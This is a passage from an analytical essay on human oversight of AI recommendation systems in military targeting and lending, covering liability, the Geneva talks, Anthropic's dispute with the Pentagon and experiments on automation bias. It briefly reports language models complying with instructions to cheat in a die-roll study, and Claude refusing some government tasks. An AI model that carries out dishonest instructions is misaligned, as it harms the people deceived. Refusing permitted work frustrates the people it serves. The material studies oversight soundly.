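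He answers two objections. The first is that the 2025 operation was easier because it involved a few fixed sites that intelligence agencies had watched for years. He agrees that this explains part of the difference, but says it does not explain the failure at Minab, where the target was not hard to find and no step in the process required anyone to question the data. The second is that armies cannot script most combat in advance. He accepts this and argues more narrowly that, at any tempo, there should be a point that an outsider can inspect, at which somebody exercised authority and confirmed the data.

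The narrower claim is persuasive, but the comparison gives it little support. Even a process that picked the wrong building 6% of the time would get three sites right 83% of the time (0.94^3), so one operation that hit three sites correctly is weak evidence for the method. Planning ahead also does not guarantee that reviewers will catch an error. Oktenli mentions the American bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, long before this kind of targeting software existed. Planners chose that target in advance and reviewers approved it, but their databases did not show that the embassy had moved.

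A judgment made early can also go out of date. Suppose 1% (an invented figure) of the buildings on a target list change their use each year. About 96 of every 1,000 entries will be wrong if staff last checked the list ten years ago (1 − 0.99^10), but fewer than one in 1,000 if they checked it a month ago. An early approval therefore needs an expiry date. A headquarters could have its software block any target whose last check is too old, and that rule would work however fast decisions are made.

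### An ally's right to refuse

The inspectable point has a second use in a coalition. A country that contributes forces usually keeps a "red card", its commander's right to refuse a strike that breaks national rules. To use it, the commander has to see the proposed target, the intelligence and the legal basis before the strike. Oktenli argues that if the process takes seconds, the commander may still formally hold this right but have no time to use it. He says NATO's current standards do not explain how a red card would work in such a process.

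He thinks allies could more easily trust a validation process that they had inspected before the operation. That would help with a list of known sites. But nobody can inspect in advance targets that the software has not yet found, so an ally would have to refuse them by category. It might exclude all targets in residential areas, or all recommendations from a model it had not tested. Such exclusions are cruder than a red card and would sometimes block a strike the ally would have supported, but the officer at 2.47 would not have to work out in ninety seconds whose standard applied.

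### Ben Green's objection

Ben Green, who studies government algorithms at the University of Michigan, thinks rules about human oversight can do more harm than good. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) surveys 41 policies that prescribe such oversight. Green argues from experiments that people who work with algorithms generally cannot do what these policies expect of them, so the policies give a false sense of security. An agency can adopt a flawed system on the assumption that a person will catch its mistakes, and when the person fails to, the agency and the vendor can blame that person.

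Human review could backfire if it leads an agency to accept a less accurate system. Suppose, using invented numbers, that reviewers catch a third of a system's errors and never overturn a correct answer. If the system is wrong 6% of the time, review reduces this to 4%. But if the agency accepts a cheaper system that is wrong 10% of the time because it expects reviewers to catch the errors, about 6.7% of its decisions will be wrong, which is more than if it had used the better system without review.

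Article 14 is open to this objection where it calls for overseers to "remain aware" of automation bias, since people can know about a bias and still have it. Wei and Shu's four properties are too, because a system could have all four while its reviewers approve everything. Supporters can reply that these proposals change the conditions of review rather than just adding a reviewer. That is a fair reply, but it is a prediction about how people will behave, and Green argues that somebody should test it before relying on it.

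His alternative is to make institutions justify a system before they use it. An agency would have to show that an algorithm is appropriate for the decision at all, and give evidence that any human oversight it proposes will work. The public could then review the justification, and the agency could not use the system without democratic approval. Article 27 of the AI Act, as passed in 2024, requires some of this. Public bodies and some companies, including those that score borrowers, must assess a system's effects on people's rights before first use and describe their arrangements for human oversight. They must notify a regulator of the result, but they do not need approval.

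Green therefore wants judgment to come earlier, as do Oktenli and the supporters of meaningful human command, but he differs from them over who should judge. An army that validates its own targeting software before a war has a strong incentive to find it satisfactory, and officers who have planned around the software will not want to hear that it is unsatisfactory. Green wrote about civilian government, and the public can hardly review a classified system, but a committee of legislators with access to the test results could provide some of the same scrutiny.

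### What states have agreed

Governments have been discussing autonomous weapons in Geneva for more than a decade, under a UN convention on conventional weapons. On 21 November 2026 they decided to begin drafting rules. More than 100 states had wanted a binding treaty, but all 128 parties to the convention have to agree, and JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes the weaker outcome to American and Russian opposition. The parties settled for a mandate "to elaborate by consensus" an instrument that may not be legally binding, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), citing the *Guardian*. Experts have two years to draft it, according to the Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026).

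The drafters will start from a report that a group of government experts adopted on 4 September. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) described the report as a sufficient basis for negotiations, although it did not reflect all the progress that states had made. The report describes an autonomous weapon as a combination of weapons and technology capable of identifying, selecting and engaging a target "without intervention by a human being operating the system". On an ordinary reading, this description excludes decision-support systems, because a person intervenes by approving the target.

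The boundary is not entirely clear. Aurel Sari, in EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), points out that the description depends on what a combination is capable of, and that its parts need only be "operating together". Software that analyses sensor data might count as part of an autonomous weapon because it could supply one with information. The rules could then cover a targeting program when it passes coordinates to a drone but not when it shows a list to a colonel. The description also leaves open how much a person must do to "intervene". If one click is enough, an army could avoid the rules by adding one, and Green's worry that oversight can make a bad system look respectable would apply to a treaty.

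The drafting mandate from November does not cover decision-support software, which fits better into the separate UN discussions on military uses of AI in general. *AI in the Military Domain* (Vestner and Cleobury, 2026) describes those discussions as a new forum for international norms.

After Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes. He added that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions" (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Voice of America reported that no written statement from the talks included this agreement (*US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, 2026). Neither government has explained how the agreement would work (Udinmwen,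 *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

Bessent's broader wording seems to cover decision-support systems, since it applies to any military decision. But it requires only that a person be involved, and a decision-support system involves a person by definition. The officer who had ninety seconds to approve a target would meet this requirement, as would an officer who had only two seconds.

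## The view that the institution and its suppliers should answer instead of one officer

When an officer has two seconds to approve a target, a headquarters, not the officer, set that pace, an intelligence agency supplied the data, a company trained the model and a procurement office bought it. Some lawyers conclude that the army should pay for the mistakes this arrangement causes, and that the supplier should pay too if its product was at fault. The army chose the arrangement, and it has the money to compensate victims and to fix what went wrong.

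An example with invented figures shows why it matters who pays. Suppose a headquarters strikes 1,000 targets, 40 of them wrongly because its data is old, and each mistake does $1 million of damage. Rechecking the whole list would cost $2 million and prevent 30 of the 40 mistakes. An army that has to pay for the damage saves $28 million by rechecking. If only the approving officers are liable, the headquarters has no financial reason to order the recheck. An officer who approves 50 of the targets will make about two mistakes, but cannot order a recheck and probably could not pay $2 million in damages. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi called the party best placed to prevent a harm the "cheapest cost avoider", which in this example is the headquarters.

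### When a state has to pay

International law already makes states responsible for what their armed forces do. Under rules that the UN's International Law Commission completed in 2001, a state commits a wrongful act when conduct attributable to it breaches one of its international obligations. Soldiers' official conduct is attributable to the state even if they exceed their orders. A state that commits a wrongful act owes full reparation, which can include compensation. A claimant generally doesn't have to identify a guilty soldier.

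But there still has to be a breach. A staff that took every feasible precaution and honestly mistook a clinic for a depot may not have broken the law of war, in which case the state owes nothing.

In *War Torts*, Crootof (2016) considers autonomous weapons, which might sink a cruise ship or shoot down a passenger jet without anybody having acted intentionally or recklessly. War crimes require wilful conduct, so nobody could be convicted, and Crootof thinks that convicting somebody anyway would be wrong. She proposes that the state should pay instead. A tort is a civil wrong that entitles the victim to compensation, and a "war tort" would be a serious violation of the law of war for which the state is liable without proof of individual fault. She compares this to the Industrial Revolution, when machines injured many people whom nobody had meant to hurt and modern tort law developed in response.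 War torts would add to criminal law, so a commander who deliberately attacked civilians could still go to prison.

The 2016 proposal still requires a violation, which may leave out the family of someone killed in the clinic. In a 2022 article, Crootof extended the proposal to civilian harm from lawful attacks. That would cover the family but cost much more, and the states that carry out the most airstrikes would have to agree to it.

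Harvard Law School PILAC, a research programme on law and armed conflict, has complained that a focus on autonomous weapons leaves out the many other military uses of the same technology. Crootof's reasoning seems to also apply to decision-support systems, because if the state pays regardless of who was at fault, a court doesn't need to establish whether the officer or the software really made the decision.

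### When a company has to pay

An employer is generally liable for wrongs its employees commit in the course of their work, even if it chose and supervised them carefully. One justification is enterprise liability, the idea that a business that profits from an activity should pay for the harm the activity predictably causes.

Employer liability normally needs an employee who did something wrong. Mihailis Diamantis, a law professor at the University of Iowa, points out that there may be no such employee when software approves the loans or trades the shares. In *The Extended Corporate Mind* (2020), he warns that companies could become increasingly immune from civil and criminal liability as they automate. He takes the philosophical thesis that a person's mind can include aids such as a calculator or an address file and applies it to companies. A company's "mind" would then include its algorithms,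 which matters for offences that require knowledge or intent.

*Employed Algorithms* (Diamantis, 2022) proposes a more practical test, under which a company "employs" an algorithm if it substantially controls the algorithm and substantially benefits from it. If the algorithm then causes harm, the company is liable as if a human employee had caused it. Diamantis argues that this would encourage companies to design and monitor their algorithms carefully, without holding liable a company that never sought to benefit from an algorithm or lacks the control to fix it.

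A bank that rents a credit model benefits from it but usually cannot retrain it. If that counts as a lack of control under this last exception, banks will prefer models they cannot change. It would be better to count the power to stop using a model as control, because a bank that rents a model still has that power.

Under product liability law, a victim can hold the supplier responsible by showing that a product was defective and caused the harm, in many cases without having to show that the manufacturer was careless. A defect is harder to prove in an AI model than in a cracked brake disc. A model that is wrong 6% of the time may be working as well as anyone promised if its supplier disclosed that error rate. The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, helps by treating software as a product and by letting courts presume a defect when technical complexity makes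 proof excessively difficult. It is due to cover products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It provides compensation for injury, damaged property and lost data, so it would not help someone who was wrongly refused a loan because of a model's error.

### Who would take care, and who would really pay

Critics may object that people will stop checking if their employer pays for their mistakes. Supporters can reply that an organisation which has to pay will want its staff to check, and can train them, give them more time or dismiss them. It can also see patterns that a court looking at one strike cannot, such as an officer who has never rejected a recommendation. But an organisation may find it cheaper to dismiss the approver than to repair the system, which would again make the approver the moral crumple zone that Elish described. Institutions and individuals can also both be liable.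 For example, a state can compensate a family and still court-martial an officer who ignored a warning.

Immunity is a harder problem, because victims often cannot sue a state or its contractors. In 2012 the International Court of Justice ruled that Italy had violated Germany's immunity by letting Italian courts hear claims over Nazi war crimes. The US Federal Tort Claims Act lets people sue the government over its employees' negligence, but excludes claims that arise abroad or from combat in wartime.

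American military contractors have their own defence, which the Supreme Court set out in *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988). A Marine helicopter pilot had drowned after a crash, and his father blamed an escape hatch that opened outwards, against the pressure of the water. The Court held that a supplier is not liable for a design defect if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the supplier warned of any dangers it knew about and the government did not. An AI supplier may struggle to meet the first condition, because a neural network's behaviour is hard to specify precisely. The third condition gives the supplier a good reason to disclose what its model does badly.

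States sometimes pay compensation voluntarily. After American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, the United States agreed to pay $4.5 million to the injured and the families of the dead, and later $28 million for the building. But China had ways to press its claim that a family living beside a fuel depot does not have. Dickinson (2018), in *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, argues that the debate has overlooked administrative accountability. An army can investigate a strike, change its procedures and withhold money from a programme without waiting for a court, though it would be judging itself.

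The remaining objection is that the wrong people pay. Fines fall on shareholders, most of whom have never heard of the claims software, and damages against an army fall on taxpayers. The reply about shareholders is fairly strong, since they received the extra profit while the company saved money on checking, and they elect the directors. It works less well for armies. In the United States, a standing Treasury fund pays most court judgments against the government, so the headquarters that skimped on checks may not notice the cost. A legislature could charge the payments to that headquarters' budget. Even then, a rich state might decide it could afford its mistakes and keep making them, so compensation could not replace rules about what armies may do.

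### Anthropic's two limits

A supplier that may have to pay for harm has a reason to restrict what customers do with its product. The AI company Anthropic kept two such restrictions on its Claude models, and in 2026 the Pentagon excluded the company from its supply chain.

According to the Northern District of California's ruling in *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026), American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop its restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". On 9 January 2026 Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the department to put an "any lawful use" provision in every contract for AI services. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but would not allow lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. As worded, neither limit covers software that recommends targets for a person to approve.

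On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it didn't, he threatened to designate it a supply-chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the limits. The judge later observed that the first threat treated Anthropic as a danger to national security, while the second treated it as essential to national security. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused. On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using the company's technology, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with it. The formal designation followed on 3 March, under two statutes.

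Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military", and wrote that the commander-in-chief and the American people should decide, not "unelected tech executives". Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Pentagon, said Anthropic's leaders had told him the department would have to call the company in real time to ask for an exception. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, argued that a supplier that keeps control over lawful military uses leaves commanders unsure whether an essential tool will work. This argument draws on the ordinary logic of command, in which voters can remove a president but not the head of Anthropic, and a commander who answers for everything a unit does needs equipment that does what the commander orders.

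Amodei agreed that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions. He said Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation and had based its limits on its knowledge of how its models behave and fail. Anthropic did not think Claude was reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and it believed existing law had not anticipated what AI could do in surveillance. It also offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

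These positions conflict less than their wording suggests. An elected government should decide what its army does, and a company can ordinarily decide what it will sell. Judge Rita Lin in California wrote that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier. The lawsuits were about what the Pentagon could do beyond that.

| | California ruling, 27 August 2026 | Washington appeals ruling, 25 September 2026 |
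|---|---|---|
| Statute | 10 U.S.C. § 3252, on national security systems | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who might create the risk | "an adversary" who may sabotage or otherwise subvert a system | "any person" who may sabotage or otherwise manipulate a product |
| Outcome | The government unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech, denied it a fair process and misapplied the statute | By two votes to one, the designation was lawful, and the claims about speech and due process failed |
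| Practical effect | Blocks the government-wide ban and the order to contractors | Lets the Pentagon remove Claude and bar it from defence work |

The statutes' different wording explains part of the split, but the judges also disagreed about how much control Anthropic had. Lin found that the company cannot see, alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon is running it. To change Claude's behaviour, Anthropic must train a new version, which the department and its cloud providers test before use. The majority in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) emphasised that Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude, and that these had more than once stopped it from performing government tasks. A dispute over whether the contract allowed the use of Claude in an overseas operation had also left the department unsure of the model. Lin had given such events less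 weight. Claude had refused requests from a health agency because the agency was using the ordinary commercial version, and Amodei had confirmed that Anthropic did not object to the overseas operation.

Both descriptions of Anthropic's control can be accurate. A supplier with no remote switch can still influence a model through training, as Park described. But every supplier has that influence, including those that accept "any lawful use". According to Lin's ruling, the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, which left distrust of Anthropic as the main difference. The appeals judges thought the Pentagon could reasonably act on that distrust. Huamani (2026) reported in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* that the majority feared Anthropic might redesign Claude to prevent it from doing work the department considered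 necessary.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argues in its petition that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, objects that the majority relied on a dictionary for key parts of its reading even though Congress had described the threats it had in mind. The court had not decided the petition by 20 November, when Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably take the case.

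The dispute affects liability whoever wins it. A supplier that warns a customer against a use and forbids it has done much of what product liability is meant to encourage. If a government insists on that use anyway and the warning proves correct, the government has a weak claim to make the supplier pay part of the damages. It would be unfair to deny suppliers any say over a use and then hold them liable for allowing it.

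### The White House accord

Liability mostly takes effect after someone has suffered harm. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, by contrast, requires companies to have their financial controls tested every year. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that on 29 September 2026 SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic promised the White House something similar for their models by signing a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight.

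The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the White House published a set agreed with the companies. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists them. By 31 December, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and "aim" to hold a meeting of an independent board committee that will review compliance.

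The accord puts responsibility on the companies as institutions, and the board committees could bring that responsibility close to the directors' oversight duty. But the accord remains voluntary, and Stan notes that it sets no deadline for auditors to finish their work. A company could meet the 31 December deadline by hiring an auditor that day, before the auditor had examined anything. Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, reported that the vice president welcomed working with AI companies rather than regulating them. However, Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was also considering whether to give the accord legal force.

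Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who will audit the auditors. Desai runs a firm that sells this kind of assessment and might gain from stricter rules, but it is a good question. In financial auditing, a public board inspects the firms that audit listed companies and can penalise them for poor work. The AI auditors will have no such inspector under the accord. They will also examine the companies that build the technology, so their reports need not show whether a bank or a headquarters gives its approvers enough time to read what the software recommends.

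## Whether people who approve AI recommendations change them

Even if a bank gives its approvers plenty of time, an auditor would still need to know whether they use it. Approvers who usually catch bad recommendations can fairly be held responsible for the ones they let through. But if they approve almost everything, the software or whoever configured it already has the real authority.

Researchers look for automation bias, in which people accept bad advice because a machine gave it, and algorithm aversion, in which they reject good advice for the same reason. The same approver can make both mistakes, so a study that measures only one can mislead.

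### Managers looking for planted errors

Wiles, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Putting AI on the Org Chart*, surveyed 1,261 managers in human resources and finance whose jobs include reviewing other people's work. Of these, 23% said their company listed AI agents on its organisation chart or on a chart of who does which work. About a week later, the managers received five job descriptions or budget documents with planted errors and had 20 minutes to review as many as they could.

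Managers in the same field all read the same documents but were told different things about who wrote them. Some read that they had used an AI tool to produce the drafts, some that the drafts came from an AI employee called ALEX-3, and some that they came from a human employee called Alex. The final analysis covers 813 managers.

When managers were asked to look for errors in documents they thought an AI tool had written, they found about 41% of the errors, and about 70% of the passages they flagged were wrong. On average, the results did not differ significantly under the other two labels, including the one that attributed the documents to a colleague.

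The label did affect managers at companies that already had AI agents on their organization charts. They found about 30% of the errors when a document's author was described as an AI employee, compared with 37% when it was described as a tool. Their combined score for finding errors and avoiding false alarms was 16% lower with the employee label. They also assigned themselves about 9 percentage points less of the responsibility for the documents, and the AI system about 8 points more.

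They also asked for a second reviewer more often, in 72% of cases rather than 50%. Wiles said in HRD's *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee* that such managers were "just kind of kicking it down the road". That may be unfair. The experiment paid managers for requesting another review if they had found fewer than half the errors, and charged them if they had found most. Managers at these companies made the right choice about 17 percentage points more often under the AI employee label than under the tool label. They did a worse job but seem to have been partly aware of it. In a real company, their request would help only if the second reviewer read the document more carefully than they had.

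The result for this group is less certain than the overall one. If 23% of the people who finished the experiment were also in this group, the result rests on about 60 managers for each label. Wiles and colleagues found no sign that company size, industry or the managers' own use of AI explained it, but companies that put software on an organisation chart may differ in other ways. BCG's *Why You Shouldn’t Treat AI Agents Like Employees* (2026), a summary of an article by some of the same researchers, reports that managers found 18% fewer errors when the AI was labelled an employee, but does not mention that the full sample showed no such effect.

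### Identifying aircraft with an AI adviser

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) gave 9,000 adults in nine countries 7 or 10 seconds to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own side or an enemy. Participants had learned to look at the taper of the wings, the shape of the wing tips and the tail. They gave an answer, usually received a recommendation from an AI or a human analyst, and could then change it. The recommendation was right or wrong at random.

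People changed their answers in 23% of cases where they received advice. That figure includes cases where the adviser agreed with them, so the rate was presumably higher when the adviser disagreed. After AI advice, people with the least background in AI changed their answers 20% of the time, those with somewhat more background 25%, and those with the most 16%. Horowitz and Kahn liken this pattern to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it.

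Horowitz and Kahn measured what people already knew about AI and did not teach them anything, so other differences between the groups could explain the curve. The results therefore don't show that a short course on AI would do more harm than no course. People were also often right to change their answers, because much of the advice was correct.

A follow-up study, *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026), gave the same task to 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point and compared them with 702 members of the public from the earlier study who were of similar age and had been to university. The comparison used the easier images, in which participants could check the answer for themselves. When the AI was wrong, cadets followed it an estimated 8.3% of the time and the comparison group 18.2%, after adjustment for factors such as sex, practice scores and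 background in AI.

The cadets also changed their answers more often when they knew the adviser had been tested extensively (8.5% of the time) than when they knew testing was still going on (4.6%). The public's rates were almost the same in both cases. Whether the adviser was an AI or a person made little difference to the cadets.

Kahn and colleagues report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials, and conclude that aversion was far more common than automation bias. The 45% figure is probably too high, because the analysis seems to include trials in which the AI agreed with the cadet's first answer. A cadet who was right and kept the answer after the AI agreed would then count as having rejected correct advice. The analysis has 516 trials, close to the 524 or so one would expect if it included every trial with AI advice, given 236 cadets, five easier images each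 and AI advice in four of the nine experimental conditions.

The result on wrong advice is more useful, though it comes from students who volunteered for a small amount of course credit. The public did the task in 2022, three years before the cadets. Kahn and colleagues suspect that West Point's training explains the difference, but they did not test the training itself.

A bigger difficulty is that the AI in this experiment was often wrong, and participants had no long record of good advice to make them complacent. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera that found people make more automation-bias errors when automation is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. The economic model of checking effort predicts the same. A cadet who resists an AI that is often wrong nine times out of ten might do much worse with one that is right 95% of the time.

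### Experiments on military targeting

The largest test with military personnel is *Black Box Warfare* (2026), by Yahli Shereshevsky, a law lecturer at the University of Haifa, with Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross. They built a replica of an AI system used in military targeting and ran two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel, according to the abstract in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026). Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than from the software, especially if the strike would cause a lot of collateral damage. The gap disappeared when participants received more detailed information, and the researchers found no evidence of automation bias.

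This study is good evidence against the assumption that soldiers will automatically defer to a machine. Shereshevsky (2026), in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, complains that lawyers and ethicists have repeated that assumption so often that it is almost conventional wisdom. He also warns that this is one study with clear limitations.

However, the comparison was between human and AI sources. Approving fewer AI recommendations helps only if the rejected ones are worse than the approved ones, and an approver who prefers human sources could also accept bad intelligence from them. The extra detail made people more willing to approve AI-supported strikes, which would be an improvement if the strikes were sound but dangerous if the detail only made a weak case look thorough.

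An officer in an experiment also has no career at stake. A commentary from the Modern War Institute at West Point argues that commanders who trust their own judgment and get it wrong may look negligent or reckless, while those who follow the AI can say they used the most advanced tool available. If armies do judge officers this way, an officer who would reject a recommendation in an experiment might approve it on duty.

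Even a sceptical approver may not reduce the number of strikes. Shereshevsky gives the example of a human-led process that finds 100 lawful targets in a year and an AI system that generates 50 a day. That is 18,250 a year, so approvers who rejected half would still approve more than 9,000.

Other military studies neither confirm nor rule out aversion. In experiments that the Australian Army Research Centre describes, AI-generated information had no detectable effect, good or bad, on people's decisions. The researchers thought this was because participants were confident in what they could perceive directly. Staff who choose targets from a headquarters can seldom perceive them directly. In *AI, trust, and the war room*, Lushenko (2026) surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges about what shapes their trust in AI for strategic decisions, but stated trust is a poor guide to whether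 they would reject a particular recommendation.

### Giving a machine a vague goal

Before anyone approves a recommendation, someone has to tell the software what to aim for. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, studied the people who give those instructions. Participants watched ten die rolls and earned one US cent for each point reported, so reporting a two as a six earned them four extra cents. In the first experiment, with 597 participants, some reported the rolls themselves and others had a machine report them.

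| How participants reported the rolls | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| Reported each roll themselves | 95% |
| Told the machine which number to report for each possible roll | About 75% |
| Chose a set of examples to train the machine | About 50% |
| Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

A second experiment, in which 801 people could choose whether to delegate, gave similar results. Köbis and colleagues think people cheat more when they can get a machine to do it without spelling out the dishonest act, for example by setting a dial towards profit instead of writing "report a six".

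The dial probably exaggerates the contrast. It had seven settings, and the researchers counted only one as honest, so people who set it at random would have been classified as honest about 14% of the time. But the main findings also held when the researchers compared the reported numbers instead of sorting people into honest and dishonest.

The stakes were a few cents, and a headquarters or an insurer has more rules and more people watching. Still, a manager who tells claims software to reduce costs, or a commander who asks targeting software for more targets, is doing something much like setting the dial. The approver sees one claim or one target at a time and may never learn what goal the software was given. A test of approvers alone would miss the choice of that goal.

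### When a person did improve the result

In a later experiment, Köbis and colleagues had 390 people write instructions in ordinary language for both human agents and AI models. Participants did not ask the AI models to cheat significantly more often than they asked the human agents. But when the instruction was to cheat fully, Llama 3.3 complied 79% of the time, and GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 98% of the time, according to their working paper. About half the human agents refused, even though they would have earned more by complying.

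All four models are old by late-2026 standards, so those percentages are a poor guide to current systems. Adding an explicit ban on misreporting the rolls to the end of the user's instructions reduced cheating the most. But whoever writes a ban has to anticipate the wrongdoing, whereas the human agents refused without one. A company that replaces its claims clerks with software may lose some people who would have objected to a bad order.

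Staff at a child-abuse hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, had a job closer to an approver's. The county uses software to score the risk to a child, and a fault had made it display some wrong scores. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues, 2020) examined staff decisions in real cases and found that they were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, even though overriding it required a supervisor's approval.

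In each case, the person could judge the machine's output by something other than the output itself. The hotline staff had a caller's account that did not depend on the score. The cadets, who also resisted most of the wrong advice, could see the aircraft and had committed to an answer before the AI gave its own. In the die-roll experiment, an agent could recognise an instruction to lie without any technical knowledge.

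A commander who has only the target's folder often lacks the evidence needed to check an AI recommendation. An organisation that wants useful review could show approvers the raw evidence first, ask for a provisional judgment, and then show them the AI's recommendation. This takes longer, and nobody could do it for 50 targets an hour, but a headquarters could reserve it for strikes near homes and schools.

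### A 96.1% approval rate

Suppose software makes 1,000 recommendations, of which 50 are wrong. A reviewer rejects 40% of the wrong ones, close to the share of errors the managers found, and 2% of the right ones. The reviewer therefore rejects 20 wrong recommendations and 19 right ones, and approves the other 961, including 30 errors. The approval rate is 96.1%.

The reviewer has removed two-fifths of the errors, reducing the share of approved recommendations that are wrong from 5% to 3.1%, so the review is more than a rubber stamp. Whether that justifies losing 19 good recommendations depends on the harm each kind of mistake does. If a wrong approval kills people and a mistaken rejection only delays an attack, the review is almost certainly worthwhile. If both mistakes cost a lender about the same amount, the review achieves very little, and the lender still has to pay the reviewer's salary.

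Very different systems and reviewers can produce the same approval rate:

| System and reviewer | Wrong recommendations | Wrong ones rejected | Right ones rejected | Approval rate | Errors approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The reviewer described above | 50 | 20 | 19 | 96.1% | 30 |
| Same system, reviewer rejects 39 at random | 50 | About 2 | About 37 | 96.1% | About 48 |
| Better system, reviewer catches every error | 10 | 10 | 29 | 96.1% | 0 |
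| Much worse system, reviewer catches few errors | 200 | 39 | 0 | 96.1% | 161 |

Someone who has only the approval rate cannot tell these cases apart, so a high rate does not prove that a company's software is good or that its staff are careless. A target for rejections would not help either, because a reviewer required to reject at least 4% of recommendations could choose them at random.

### What a live test would need

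To tell whether a reviewer approves recommendations because the system is good or because the reviewer is careless, an organisation has to know which recommendations are wrong before the reviewer sees them. It can do this by planting errors. Airport security agencies already do something similar by adding images of weapons to X-rays of passengers' bags. A bank could plant false loan applications, and a headquarters could plant targets with outdated information in their folders, as long as approving one removed it from the list instead of starting an attack.

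The test would need many planted errors. If a reviewer caught 40 of 100, their true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 30% to 50%. Five planted errors a month would be too few to judge anyone. The errors would also have to be as hard to spot as real ones, and rare enough that reviewers did not start looking for them. The test should include correct recommendations too, because a reviewer who rejected everything would catch every error.

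Results should be available for each reviewer as well as for the group. If reviewers catch 40% of the AI's errors on average, each of them could be catching 40%, or half could be catching 80% and the other half none. In the second case, a manager could retrain or move the reviewers who catch none. *Delegation and Verification under AI*, a theoretical paper, finds that very small differences in people's ability to check AI output can lead to large differences in how much they rely on AI.

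Logged review times would show whether approvers had enough time to review a recommendation. An approver who opened a 30-page folder for four seconds did not read it. A long review time is weaker evidence, since the folder may have been open while the approver was doing something else. The log would also have to include which pages the approver opened and how many other decisions were waiting.

Override rates from live systems become informative once somebody checks the decisions afterwards. The checkers would have to review both approved and rejected recommendations, without knowing which were which. This is difficult in war, because an army that rejects a target may never find out what was in the building. The army could give a random sample of approved and rejected recommendations to analysts with other intelligence who did not use the software's folder. The sample would have to be large,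 because in the example above, 100 approved recommendations would contain only about three errors.

Few organisations seem to collect this kind of evidence. People Managing People's *Who Gets to Disagree With the Model?* argues that most already have policies on AI oversight but lack evidence about the authority those policies give people. The experiments cannot supply that evidence, because none followed approvers through months of mostly correct recommendations, with a queue waiting and a superior who wanted results.

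Even a complete record of approvals and rejections would omit the options that the software never displayed. War on the Rocks (2026) distinguishes this failure to display options from automation bias, in which the commander sees the alternatives but gives them too little weight. To detect missing options, an organisation would have to ask people to list the options for a sample of cases without using the software, then compare their lists with the one the approver saw.

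## Military cases before 2026: the Vincennes, Patriot missiles and target lists in Gaza

Real operations have the pressure and consequences that the experiments lacked, but investigators can seldom establish what each person knew at the time. The case of the USS *Vincennes*, an American cruiser that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, is an exception. The ship's combat system, Aegis, recorded the airliner's path second by second, along with the buttons the crew pressed and the data available on their consoles. Investigators could therefore compare what crew members reported with what they could have read there.

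### An airliner that climbed while the crew reported a dive

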